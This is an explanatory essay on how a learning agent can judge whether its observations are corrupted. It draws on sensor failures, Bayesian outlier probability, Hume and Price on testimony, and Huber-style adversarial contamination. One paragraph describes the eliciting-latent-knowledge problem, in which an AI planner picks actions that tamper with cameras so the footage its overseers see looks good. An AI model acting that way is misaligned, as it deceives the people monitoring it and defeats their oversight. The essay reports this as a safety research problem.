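# When a learning agent should treat its own observations as corrupted

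## What counts as a corrupted observation

A learning agent is anything that revises its beliefs as observations come in, such as a person, a research team or a computer program. It usually observes what it wants to know about indirectly, through a dial, a report or a stream of numbers, and the process that produces these sometimes breaks down. If the agent takes every reading at face value, it will then learn things that are false, but it will miss real discoveries if it throws out whatever surprises it. Statisticians, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have studied when to give a reading less weight and when to discard it, and they do not fully agree.

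A thermometer on the wall of a room has shown about 20 °C for hours, then jumps to 26 °C within a minute. If the instrument is a poor one, ordinary noise could account for the jump. Someone may have opened an oven nearby, briefly warming the air. The heating may have come on, in which case 26 °C is the new normal and the old readings are out of date. The agent may have had the wrong idea of the room because it had watched only on cloudy days and never learned how fast the sun heats the place. Or a wire may have come loose, so that the reading no longer depends on the air temperature.

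The display looks the same in every case, but the agent's response should depend on the cause. It should average out noise, remember the oven, change its estimate permanently if the heating is on, and rebuild its model if the sun is the cause. It should disregard the reading as evidence about the air only if the cause is a loose wire.

### Observations, latent quantities and outliers

The observation is what the agent receives, here the number 26. The latent quantity is what the agent wants to learn from the observation but does not see directly, here the temperature of the room. Metrologists call this the measurand, defined in JCGM's international vocabulary of measurement (*2.3 measurand*) as the "quantity intended to be measured". Computer scientists often represent the relation between the two as a hidden Markov model. In the notation of *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), a latent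 state z changes from one moment to the next, and each observation x depends only on the state at that moment. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) describes inferring states from observations as a denoising operation. This inference succeeds only if x depends on z in roughly the way the agent supposes.

A corrupted observation is a reading from a process that has lost its normal connection to the latent quantity. A cheap thermometer that scatters by half a degree is noisy but not corrupted, since its readings still go up when the room warms. Corruption depends on the process that produced the reading, not on the size of the error. If the wire is loose and the display happens to show 20 °C in a room at 20 °C, the observation is corrupted even though it is correct.

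An outlier is an observation far from the others, or far from what the agent predicted, whatever the cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it by distance alone. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?* gives an example with 90 numbers, the middle half of which lie between about 430 and 742. A common rule sets an upper limit by adding one and a half times the width of that range to its upper end, which gives 1,211. One value, 1,441, is above this limit, so it counts as an outlier. The rule doesn't show what caused the value, and NIST advises analysts to find out before they consider removing it.

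Some definitions of "outlier" include the cause. A forensic standard for scanning firearms, which appears in NIST's *Outliers*, reserves the term for points that received an erroneous signal and no longer represent the real surface. However, *Outlier Detection Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Zhang, Meratnia and Havinga, 2010) lists noise and errors, real events and malicious attacks as possible sources of outliers. Because these sources are so different, it seems better to use "outlier" only to describe a point's distance from the other data, and to argue separately about its cause.

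### True outliers and normal-looking faults

On 22 January 1943, the recording thermometer in Spearfish, South Dakota, rose from −4 °F to 45 °F (about −20 °C to 7 °C) in two minutes. The US National Weather Service treats the reading as genuine, although such a jump looks like an instrument fault, and other evidence supports it. A second recorder, in Rapid City, rose 49 °F in twenty minutes later that morning. Plate-glass windows cracked, and thick frost formed on car windshields as the cars met the front. Arctic air and warmer Pacific air had met along the slopes of the Black Hills, and the boundary between them was moving back and forth over the towns.

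Sometimes a true outlier exposes a mistake in the model that made it surprising. On 1 January 1995, a laser on Draupner E, an oil platform in the North Sea, recorded a wave nearly 26 metres high. The engineer Per Sparrevik recalls in the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute's *Proof* that he and his colleagues first thought the data was a technical error. But pressure gauges in the foundations and accelerometers on the deck had recorded the same impact.

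Haver's *A Possible Freak Wave Event Measured at the Draupner Jacket* describes a wave that was surprising for the sea in which it occurred. Engineers already expected a wave of around 27 metres in that area about once a century, so the height alone was within the design figures. But the significant wave height, the average of the highest third of the waves, was about 12 metres. In such a sea, engineers expected the largest wave to be about 20 metres, occasionally 10 to 15% more, with a crest about 15 metres above still water. This crest reached about 18.5 metres. Haver wrote that none of the basic engineering approaches pointed to such a crest in a 12-metre sea, but he thought the measurement was of good quality. According to the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute, later measurements confirmed that such waves are much more common than the bell-curve theory of the time implied, so the reading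 was an outlier only relative to a mistaken prediction.

The reverse case, a corrupted reading that looks normal, contributed to the loss of an Airbus A320 off the French coast near Perpignan on 27 November 2008. The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The wings stall if this angle grows too large, and the flight computers use the sensors to prevent that. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water got inside. The water froze at about 32,000 feet. *Information Sheet I*, from the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight and stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight.

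The two angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation; the extracts from the investigators' full report that Albright reproduces give 3.8 for the second. These were ordinary values for cruising flight, the two sensors agreed with each other, and the monitoring system gave no warning. Some forty minutes later the crew slowed the aircraft to check that the stall protection worked. The true angle rose, but the frozen sensors' readings did not change, and the protection never came on. The first stall warning came from sensor 3, which still worked. The crew lost control and all seven people on board died.

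The one clue had been a growing gap between two estimates of the aircraft's weight. The flight computers calculate one from the angle of attack and the other by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. A message on a cockpit display flagged the gap, but the crew did not notice it. The readings themselves looked fine, so the evidence of corruption came from comparing them with a different kind of measurement.

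On 5 November 2014, a sensor on a Lufthansa A321 out of Bilbao stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later another stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The aircraft compares its three sensors and discounts one that disagrees. As the security firm Pen Test Partners points out, it therefore discarded the only valid reading. It kept the two corrupted readings because they agreed. The aircraft began a descent that the pilots had not commanded, but they recovered and it was not damaged. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* adds that Airbus then warned operators about probes that block at the same angle.

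Faults this hard to notice are common enough that engineers have named them. A stuck-value fault replaces the signal with a constant, and VTNSI's *Stuck Value Fault* gives a formula that can place the constant close to the signal's own average. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types*, by Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, catalogues the faults they had met in real deployments. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, draws on that catalogue for the offset fault, in which every reading is wrong by the same amount. A thermometer with an offset of six degrees still shows warm days and cool nights, and no single reading stands out. Sharma and colleagues concede that without the true values to compare against, "fault" strictly means only a departure from what one expected. An agent without those values therefore has to infer corruption from how far its readings are from what it expected.

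### Anscombe's three sources of variability

*Rejection of Outliers* (Anscombe, 1960) gives the standard account of where unusual readings come from. Its example is an investigator who wants to know the heights of the people who work at a particular place. The readings will vary for three reasons.

When an investigator measures the heights of people at a workplace, inherent variability is the variation that would remain if every measurement were perfect, because people differ in height. Measurement error comes from using the instrument and includes arithmetic mistakes in processing the recorded measurements. If the investigator reads to the nearest centimetre, the reading error should stay within half a centimetre, but sometimes it does not. Execution error is any other difference between what the investigator meant to do and what happened, such as measuring a person who does not work there,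 measuring something other than height, or choosing a biased sample.

Suppose nine employees are measured at 1.70 m tall and a tenth reading is 2.10 m. The average of all ten is 1.74 m. If the tall person was a visitor who joined the queue, the reading is an execution error, and dropping it gives the correct average of 1.70 m. If the tall person works there, 1.74 m is correct, and dropping the reading gives the average height of a different group. Inherent variability is therefore no reason to drop a reading, however extreme. Anscombe makes the same point about a farm or a factory, where most of the variation in output is inherent and the investigator ought to measure the mean yield with extremes included.

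He did allow an analyst who knows that an outlier reflects the population to leave it out of a calculation that extreme values would upset, provided the report mentions it. If a reading is known to come from a gross error that can't be corrected, he thought the analyst could discard the observation "and all memory of it", because the act of observing had failed. He called such readings spurious. The term is slightly narrower than "corrupted" because it requires an abnormally large error. The frozen sensors over Perpignan were at first very nearly right, so their early readings would not have been spurious. He also noted that analysts can seldom check directly whether a reading is spurious, so they usually have to guess.

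### The tools of probability

Probability theory makes that conjecture more disciplined. A prior is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before it takes the new observation into account. For sensor faults a sensible prior depends heavily on the equipment: Sharma and colleagues found faults in fewer than 0.01% of the samples in one six-month data set and in close to 20% in another that covered three months. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observation that arrived. Bayes' rule combines them:

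P(H | x) = P(x | H) × P(H) / P(x)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, P(x | H) is the likelihood of observation x under H, and P(x) is the total probability of x over all the hypotheses the agent considers. The posterior, P(H | x), is the probability of H once the agent has seen x.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the heating is on. A reading above 25 °C has a probability of 60% if the heating is on and 3% if it is off. The agent then sees 26 °C. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for on and 0.80 × 0.03 = 0.024 for off, so the posterior probability that the heating is on is 0.12 / 0.144, or about 83%. Neither hypothesis is about the condition of the thermometer. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the agent's list, so an agent that has left faults off the list can never conclude that there is one.

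Likelihoods for numerical readings often come from the normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve where small deviations from the centre are common and large ones very rare. The standard deviation measures the curve's width. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the centre, and about 1 in 370 falls more than three away. If a thermometer's noise is normal with a standard deviation of half a degree, a reading six degrees off is twelve standard deviations out, and the chance of an error at least that large is below 1 in 10³². Taken literally, that probability rules out noise, but it doesn't help the agent choose among the oven, the heating, the sun and the loose wire.

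An estimator, such as the mean or the median, is a rule that turns a set of observations into a guess about the latent quantity. For the readings 20.1, 19.8, 20.0, 20.2 and 26.0, the mean is 21.2 and the median, the middle value, is 20.1. If the last reading is corrupted, the median is a much better guess.

### Corruption depends on what the agent wants to know

Whether a reading is corrupted depends on the question the agent is asking. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod whose specified length is its length at 20 °C. An accurate measurement in a room at 23 °C gives the rod's current length, which is the wrong value for its specified length. The investigator knows how temperature affects the rod's length and can correct for it. A reading caused by a loose wire can't be corrected, but it is still good evidence for a technician who wants to know the state of the wire.

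The limiting case is an agent whose only goal is to predict its next input. Ray Solomonoff described such an agent in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) sets out a version in which the agent receives one bit per turn and must give a probability for the next. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs that print bits, and shorter programs get larger priors. After each bit, the agent eliminates every program that would have printed something else, then predicts with those that remain.

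Whether an observation counts as corrupted depends on what the agent is trying to learn. Suppose an agent receives bits from a thermometer that jams after a thousand readings and sends only zeros from then on, and the agent discards any program whose output doesn't match those bits. A program that describes the room perfectly but leaves out the jam will be discarded the first time it outputs a 1 after the jam, while programs that describe the room followed by the jam will be kept. If the agent's aim is to know the room, it has rejected a correct description because of a broken instrument. If its aim is only to predict the bits, it was right to discard the program, and none of its inputs are corrupted, because the bits themselves are all it is trying to get right.

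Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a more general version in which hypotheses assign probabilities to bits. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that came, then rescales the weights. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual bit. On any sequence whatever, the agent's total penalty exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the prior weight of that hypothesis. If the room-then-jam hypothesis started with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the agent loses at most 200 bits to it over all time, however long the jam lasts. The guarantee makes no exception for broken sensors and needs none. (With every computable hypothesis included, no computer can carry out the method, so it serves as an ideal.)

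A pure predictor may still give a momentary spike little weight, because a spike often does little to help predict the next reading. It may even use hypotheses that include a room, a wire and a fault, but its goal does not concern the room itself. Soares asks whether an agent that must learn about the world should score better for building new sensors, and remarks that Solomonoff's prediction task cannot settle such questions. An agent that wants to know the room's temperature has a reason to replace a jammed thermometer, even though its constant reading is about the easiest input to predict.

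The same gap appears in AI safety as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model trained to predict what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model can then predict the footage perfectly, and its internal workings may even reflect the tampering, but the footage people see no longer depends on what is happening in front of the cameras.

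## When a surprising observation is probably false

An agent that considers faults as a possible explanation for its readings needs an estimate of how often readings are corrupted and some idea of what corrupted readings look like. It can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a particular reading is corrupted.

### The probability of corruption

The contamination share, written ε, is the fraction of observations that are corrupted. Let f(x) be the density of sound readings at x, meaning the probability per degree that a working thermometer shows a value close to x. Let g(x) be the same thing for a broken one. Corrupted readings near x turn up in proportion to εg(x), and sound readings near x in proportion to (1 − ε)f(x), so

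P(corrupted | x) = εg(x) / (εg(x) + (1 − ε)f(x))

Wallace's *On the identification of outliers in a simple model* uses this expression for normal readings mixed with occasional errors that can fall anywhere in a range. The astronomy paper *Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA)* (2023) also gives it as a measure of how bad each data point is.

The reading affects the probability of corruption only through the ratio of g(x) to f(x). A low f(x) alone is therefore no reason for suspicion; the reading must also be more likely under some rival explanation. If a working thermometer with a scatter of one degree shows 20.137 °C, it had only about one chance in 2,500 of showing exactly that figure, but nobody would suspect a fault, because a broken thermometer was even less likely to show it. If corrupted readings had the same distribution as sound ones, the probability of corruption would stay at ε however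 extreme the reading was.

### The thermometer

Suppose a thermometer's uncorrupted readings are normally distributed around 20 °C with a standard deviation of one degree. One reading in a thousand is corrupted. A corrupted reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 100-degree range, so the density of corrupted readings, g, is 0.01 per degree across that range.

At 23 °C, three standard deviations out, f is about 0.0044. The corrupted part is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, so the probability of corruption is only 0.2%, because faults that land there are much rarer than sound readings. At 26 °C the corrupted part is still 0.00001, but f drops to about 0.000000006, and the probability of corruption is 99.9%. Corruption becomes more likely than not at about 4.6 standard deviations. If one reading in twenty is corrupted, that threshold falls to about 3.6.

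| Distance from 20 °C | Corrupted, if ε = 0.001 | Corrupted, if ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.0025% | 0.13% |
| 3 degrees | 0.2% | 11% |
| 4 degrees | 7% | 80% |
| 5 degrees | 87% | 99.7% |
| 6 degrees | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A reading of 20 °C lowers the probability of a fault, since a broken thermometer would seldom give that reading by chance. Working and broken thermometers are equally likely to give a reading about 2.7 degrees from the expected temperature, and only readings farther away are evidence of a fault.

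Physicists at KSTAR, a Korean fusion experiment, apply a version of this calculation to their plasma sensors, which can fail when stray laser light gets in or a signal is too weak. In *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that 0.3% of readings are bad and that bad readings scatter twenty times as widely as good ones. Under these assumptions, a reading more than about 4.2 standard deviations from its expected value is more likely to be bad than good.

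So far the agent has considered only noise and faults. Suppose it also knows that the heating occasionally comes on and holds the room at 26 °C, with the usual one-degree scatter in the readings, and that this accounts for one reading in 10,000. When the display shows 26 °C, the heating scores 0.0001 × 0.4 = 0.00004, against 0.00001 for a fault and almost zero for noise. The heating is now about 80% likely to be the cause, and a fault about 20%. The heating is ten times rarer than a fault, but a reading of 26 °C is forty times more likely when the heating is on than when there is a fault.

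This works only if the agent had some reason to expect 26 °C specifically. If the rare event could have brought the room to any temperature in the 100-degree range, the reading would be no more likely under the event than under a fault, and the event's probability would be about 9%. An agent that makes up an event to fit the reading after seeing it could accept any faulty reading as real.

### Hume on miracles and Price on lotteries

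Well before statisticians had a formula for this problem, David Hume argued in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* that people trust testimony only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. But experience also counts against a report of something unusual, and the more unusual the event, the weaker the testimony is as evidence. When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

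Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, thought that Hume had made a basic mistake. According to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), Price wrote roughly half of that essay himself, partly to refute Hume. He replied to Hume openly in 1767, pointing out that any particular lottery result is extremely improbable beforehand, yet people rightly believe ordinary testimony about who won.

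Suppose a newspaper prints the winning lottery number correctly 99% of the time, and the lottery has ten million tickets. A reader who compares the one-in-ten-million chance of a particular number winning with the one-in-a-hundred chance of an error will disbelieve every result the paper prints. The reader should instead consider the chance that the paper would print this particular number by mistake. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong numbers, that chance is one in a hundred divided by ten million, or one in a billion. The chance that this number won and the paper reported it correctly is 99 times as large, so the report is still 99% likely to be correct.

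Now suppose that the paper prints the same number whenever it makes an error, perhaps because someone at the printing works holds that ticket. The paper is still 99% accurate, and that number is as unlikely to win as any other. Only g differs from the previous case, but when the paper prints that number, the chance that the ticket really won is only about one in 100,000.

Price had noticed the effect. He said people would readily believe that number 1,500 came first out of the wheel but would hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally likely. He also imagined people who bet that a certain number would come first. They would doubt a report of that number from a man who knew of the bet but believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

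Price went too far, however, when he claimed that an honest witness who errs one time in ten gives every event odds of nine to one, even the drawing of the only black ball among 99 white ones. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* considers a witness who lies one time in ten. If the witness announces number 79 from an urn of a thousand numbers, and has no reason to prefer it, the probability that it was drawn is 9/10. If the witness announces the one white ball in an urn with 999 black ones, the probability is 9/1008, or less than 1%. The results differ because a false report of the number could name any of 999 numbers, while every false report of a black ball must be "white". By the same arithmetic, the probability that Price's black ball was drawn is about 8%.

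Price's position is defensible if his witness's record covers only reports of this kind. If nine in ten of the witness's past reports of black balls in similar draws were true, then the odds that a new one is true are nine to one by definition. Much of the disagreement is about which record to use. The reader needs to know how often reports like this one are true, and that record is hard to get for events that happen rarely or never.

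Hume's rule is sound if "the falsehood of the testimony" means a false report of this particular event, with its probability calculated as in the lottery. But then the rule's force against miracles depends on how often people report miracles falsely. Hume argues that they do so often, because people enjoy wonder, believers may lie for a holy cause, and gossips in country towns spread rumors that any two young people who have met will marry. He is arguing that false reports concentrate on miracles, as they did on the one ticket in the lottery. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, says that how to interpret and assess Hume's argument is still highly controversial.

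Improbability can even count in favour of a report when two witnesses agree. Laplace considers two witnesses to a draw from an urn, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and one who does so seven times in ten. If both say that number 2 was drawn, the chance that they are wrong is 1 in 22 when the urn holds two numbers, but 1 in 2,080 when it holds a hundred, because two liars would seldom pick the same number out of so many. He assumes that the witnesses have no secret agreement. The two sensors over Perpignan agreed because the same rinse had let water into both, so their agreement was much weaker evidence.

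### Jaynes on telepathy and deception

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes discusses a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 trials, chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She was reported to have made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations more. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable if her true success rate was the reported 25.36% as they are if it was 20%. Jaynes put his prior probability for telepathy at around one in ten billion. If chance were the only alternative to telepathy, the data would far outweigh that prior, and he would have to believe in telepathy.

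But he was reading a report, and a report can have other causes. The experimenters may have kept poor records or left out her bad days, she may have used a small mirror, or someone may have made up the results. Jaynes calls all of these deception, even honest mistakes, and supposes that they could produce the reported data about as easily as telepathy could.

Suppose deception had a prior probability of one in a thousand. (Jaynes gives no figure, but thinks each form of deception more likely than telepathy.) The data rule out chance but leave the ratio of deception to telepathy at ten million to one. Both therefore become about a thousand times more probable, with deception rising from 0.1% to almost 100% and telepathy from one in ten billion to one in ten million.

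In this calculation, the evidence does make telepathy more probable, so Jaynes slightly overstates the problem when he says that such evidence has the opposite of its intended effect. Telepathy would become less probable only if the report were more than a thousand times as likely under deception as under telepathy. Jaynes is right that a more spectacular score doesn't help, and neither would another 37,100 trials under the same conditions, since a cheat could produce those results too.

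Jaynes's conclusion doesn't depend on assuming that a cheat would aim for exactly the reported score. Deception could explain any score, not just 25%, so a fair version of the hypothesis should spread its probability over all the scores that cheating might produce. Spreading it evenly over every score from 0 to 37,100 makes the reported score about 180 times less probable than it is under telepathy of exactly the right strength, but the odds still favour deception by more than 50,000 to one.

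### When disbelief becomes dogmatic

Jaynes argues that he is not being dogmatic, since he knows of nothing that rules out the ordinary explanations. This seems right as long as some possible evidence could change his mind. Suppose telepathy would always pass a certain check and deception would pass it only one time in a hundred. Passing four such checks, each guarding against a different form of deception, would turn odds of ten million to one against telepathy into ten to one in favour. A sceptic who accepts the prior odds and the quality of the checks but still refuses to revise those odds is being dogmatic.

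If an agent gives an event a prior probability of exactly zero, no observation can raise it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Hume comes close to this position when he says that uniform experience is a full proof against a miracle. He thinks an Indian prince who had never seen frost reasoned justly when he refused to believe the first reports of it, and that the prince needed very strong testimony. But if a lifetime of seeing only liquid water had made the prince certain that water never freezes, no testimony could have been strong enough. Price's view of induction allows for exceptions. Even after a solid has landed on the same face a million times, he thinks there is still about one chance in a million that the next throw will differ.

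Reasonable disbelief can also turn out to be wrong. Jaynes writes that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study. He and G. L. Bretthorst at first met similar disbelief when they found a way of estimating frequencies that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have readily accepted a claim of a 50% improvement. The two won acceptance by giving away the program, so that doubters could run it on data they chose themselves. More results from the same two people would not have made the doubters less suspicious.

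### When the agent does not know ε or g

An agent rarely knows ε or g. Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, say it can treat them as unknowns, give them priors and average over them. One prior they suggest makes every contamination share from 0 to 1 equally likely. They concede that their normal curve for bad points "must be wrong in detail", but argue that most of the benefit comes from modelling bad points at all. They find that the choice of priors makes little difference to the fitted line when data are numerous and mostly good.

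An agent with only a few readings has more trouble identifying a false one. Sivia's *Dealing with Duff Data* shows that when two measurements disagree badly, the calculation can show that one is probably wrong but not which one. It takes a third measurement to begin to settle that. Wallace cites a comparison by P. R. Freeman, who tried three models of the errors on four data sets. The models were rather poor at finding outliers, and the results depended heavily on what Freeman assumed about the errors.

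Not knowing the fault rate ε matters more for some decisions than for others. If the agent only has to decide between noise and a fault, the thermometer's reading of 26 °C is more than 99% likely to be a fault whether ε is 0.01% or 20%, roughly the lowest and highest rates that Sharma and colleagues found. Being wrong about f, the distribution of sound readings, matters more. If sound readings actually have a standard deviation of two degrees, 26 °C is only three standard deviations from the mean, and with ε at 0.1% the probability of a fault falls from 99.9% to under 0.5%.

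If the heating could also explain the reading, its probability depends heavily on ε, falling from about 98% at a fault rate of 0.01% to about 2% at 20%. The shape of g matters just as much, since a fault that tends to produce 26 °C would make that reading about as likely as the heating would, and an agent may have to consider a set of possible shapes. When even the rough fault rate is in doubt, a second thermometer is likely to help more than a better estimate of ε. If it also shows 26 °C, and the two don't fail together, the heating becomes more likely than not even at a fault rate of 20%.

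## Assumptions about how corruption arises

A contamination model is an assumption about how many observations are corrupted and what the corrupted ones can look like. Some models describe the faults in detail. If such a model is correct, an agent with enough readings may be able to recover the latent quantity as exactly as it likes. Other models assume almost nothing about the faults except how common they are. These models are less likely to be wrong, but some error remains however much data the agent collects.

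### Gross errors with a known form

The mildest of these models gives corrupted readings a definite distribution. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes a version from the statistician John Tukey. Most readings come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a small share come from one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. The errors fall equally on both sides of the truth, so the average of many readings still approaches it, but more slowly. If one reading in ten comes from the wider distribution, the variance rises from 1 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. An agent that averages its readings then needs 80% more of them for the same accuracy.

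One in ten is a realistic share of corrupted observations. Hampel collected estimates of gross errors in real data, including 8–12% in a spot check of medical records and at least 5% in readings of seismograms. He concluded that real data usually contain 5–10% wrong values, though one analyst could find no errors in a set of about 3,000 points.

The thermometer whose faults are spread evenly over a 100-degree range and the KSTAR plasma sensors also belong here, since in both cases the agent assumes how the faults are distributed. A wrong assumption can mislead the agent. For example, if a loose wire only makes a thermometer read too warm, the average settles above the true temperature, and further readings make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

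### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model that makes no assumption about the shape of the faults. Each reading comes from the distribution

(1 − ε)F + εG

where F is the distribution of sound readings, ε is the contamination share and G can be any distribution at all. Because G is open, the model is a set of distributions, a device that some theories of rational belief also use. An agent that adopts it wants an estimator that does well for every G, including the worst.

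Statisticians often describe the worst case as an adversary's choice. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) lets Huber's adversary choose G, the distribution of corrupted values, with full knowledge of the true distribution F and the agent's method. Each reading then has the same probability of being corrupted, and the corrupted values are independent of one another. The corruption need not be deliberate, since a badly placed heater can bias a thermometer as much as a saboteur can.

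### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

Stronger adversaries choose which readings to corrupt. Canonne and colleagues define an oblivious adversary as one that decides which readings to replace, and with what, before anyone draws the sample. It can coordinate the false values, for example by making them all equal, but it cannot react to the uncorrupted ones. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample first. If it may alter ten out of a hundred temperature readings, it can replace the ten coldest with warm ones.

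Ordinary faults can also be partly adaptive. For example, a sensor that cuts out in the heat corrupts the readings that would have shown the heat. One proof in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) uses a partly adaptive adversary, whose decision about each reading depends on that reading but not on the others.

The word "oblivious" has other meanings in this literature. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) applies it to an adversary who changes the distribution of readings before the sample is drawn. In the paper's main example, the change can be up to ε in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This adversary can make cold readings rarer as well as add warm ones. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless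 Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) uses the word for a much milder model, in which an agent can eventually find the right answer even when most of its data are corrupted.

### Whether it matters that the adversary sees the data

For a long time statisticians had little reason to think that seeing the data helped an adversary much. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution takes about the same number of readings whether or not the adversary sees them, and Canonne and colleagues note that the same appears to hold for several other estimation problems.

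Blanc and Valiant proved a general version of this. Any method that works against an oblivious adversary can be made to work against the corresponding adaptive one if the agent collects a much larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. The adversary sees everything the agent collected but does not know which readings the agent will use, so it loses most of its advantage. The result covers adversaries who add, delete or replace readings.

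The larger sample that Blanc and Valiant prove sufficient grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so for a method that needs 1,000 readings it is on the order of a trillion, before other factors. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of values that the adversary can substitute for a reading. Computer scientists usually ignore polynomial factors, and by that standard the two adversaries are equivalent, but one may still be much worse than the other for an agent with a fixed number of readings.

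Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Suppose an agent draws 10,000 serial numbers at random to find out whether a million or half a million are in circulation. It should expect about 50 repeated pairs in the first case and about 100 in the second. An adaptive adversary who may delete 2% of the draws can remove all the repeats in either case, so the agent can't use them to tell the cases apart. An oblivious adversary can't target the repeats because it doesn't know which numbers will repeat. Blanc and Valiant show that, to estimate how many of m possible values are in use, roughly √m draws are enough against oblivious deletion, but roughly m are needed against adaptive deletion.

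Canonne and colleagues found a gap between the adaptive and oblivious adversaries in a more familiar problem, deciding whether the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is zero or at least some set distance from it. When the number of dimensions is very large, the agent needs about 1/ε times as many readings against the adaptive adversary as against the oblivious one, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1% corruption, that is a hundredfold difference. They also give evidence that the gap closes if the agent can use only methods that run in a reasonable time, because the known method for exploiting the oblivious adversary's ignorance is too slow.

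The equivalence fails when a reading can take infinitely many values. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that an agent can learn when an oblivious adversary adds false readings, but cannot learn from any amount of data when an adaptive adversary adds them. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the larger sample in their result becomes infinite in such a case. Lechner and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived. For the simple task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) shows that an agent needs comparable sample sizes against the two adversaries, after a slight adjustment to ε.

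For most practical estimates, then, an agent gains little by assuming that whatever corrupts some of its readings cannot see the rest. The assumption matters more when the answer depends on a few informative observations, as with the repeated serial numbers.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Even Huber's adversary, the weakest of the three, can cause a permanent error. Suppose a thermometer's sound readings are normally distributed around the true temperature with a standard deviation of one degree, and 10% of readings are corrupted. Let f₁ be the density of sound readings in a room at 20.00 °C, and f₂ the density in a room at 20.28 °C. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart if there are densities g₁ and g₂ for the corrupted readings such that

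0.9f₁ + 0.1g₁ = 0.9f₂ + 0.1g₂

Corruption can only add to the part that comes from sound readings, so the shared distribution must be at least as high as both 0.9f₁ and 0.9f₂ at every temperature. The lowest curve that meets this condition is 0.9 times the larger of f₁ and f₂ at each temperature. Since the area under any distribution is one, suitable g₁ and g₂ exist exactly when the area under this curve is at most one.

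The two bell curves cross halfway between their centres, at 20.14 °C. Below that point f₁ is larger, and above it f₂ is. Write δ for the gap between the centres, and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal value is below z. Each of the two pieces has area Φ(δ/2), so the condition for any share ε is

2(1 − ε)Φ(δ/2) ≤ 1

The largest gap that the adversary can hide is therefore δ = 2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With ε = 0.1, the gap is 2Φ⁻¹(0.556) ≈ 2 × 0.14 = 0.28 degrees. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states the same condition for any two distributions, which an agent can't distinguish if their total variation distance is no more than ε/(1 − ε).

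The readings have the same distribution in both rooms, so in the long run an estimator must give the same answer in both. An answer of 20.14 °C is wrong by 0.14 degrees in either room, and any other answer is further off in one of them. With more readings, the agent can estimate the shared distribution more precisely, but it still can't tell which room it is in. Without corruption, the average of about 50 readings would have a standard error of 0.14 degrees, and a million readings would reduce it to 0.001. With 10% corruption, collecting far more than the first few hundred readings improves the worst-case accuracy little.

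The corrupted readings that produce this result are not outliers, so an agent that examined them one at a time would have no reason to suspect most of them. They all fall above the midpoint of 20.14 °C in the cooler room and below it in the warmer room. Their average distance from the midpoint is only about 1.26 degrees, and roughly 99% of them are within three degrees of it.

The median does as well as any estimator can in this situation. To push it up as far as possible, the adversary puts every corrupted reading far above the sound ones. Half of all readings must lie below the median, and these are now all sound, so the median settles at the distance t above the true temperature where

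(1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2

This gives t = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is half the largest hidden gap. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, even with unlimited data.

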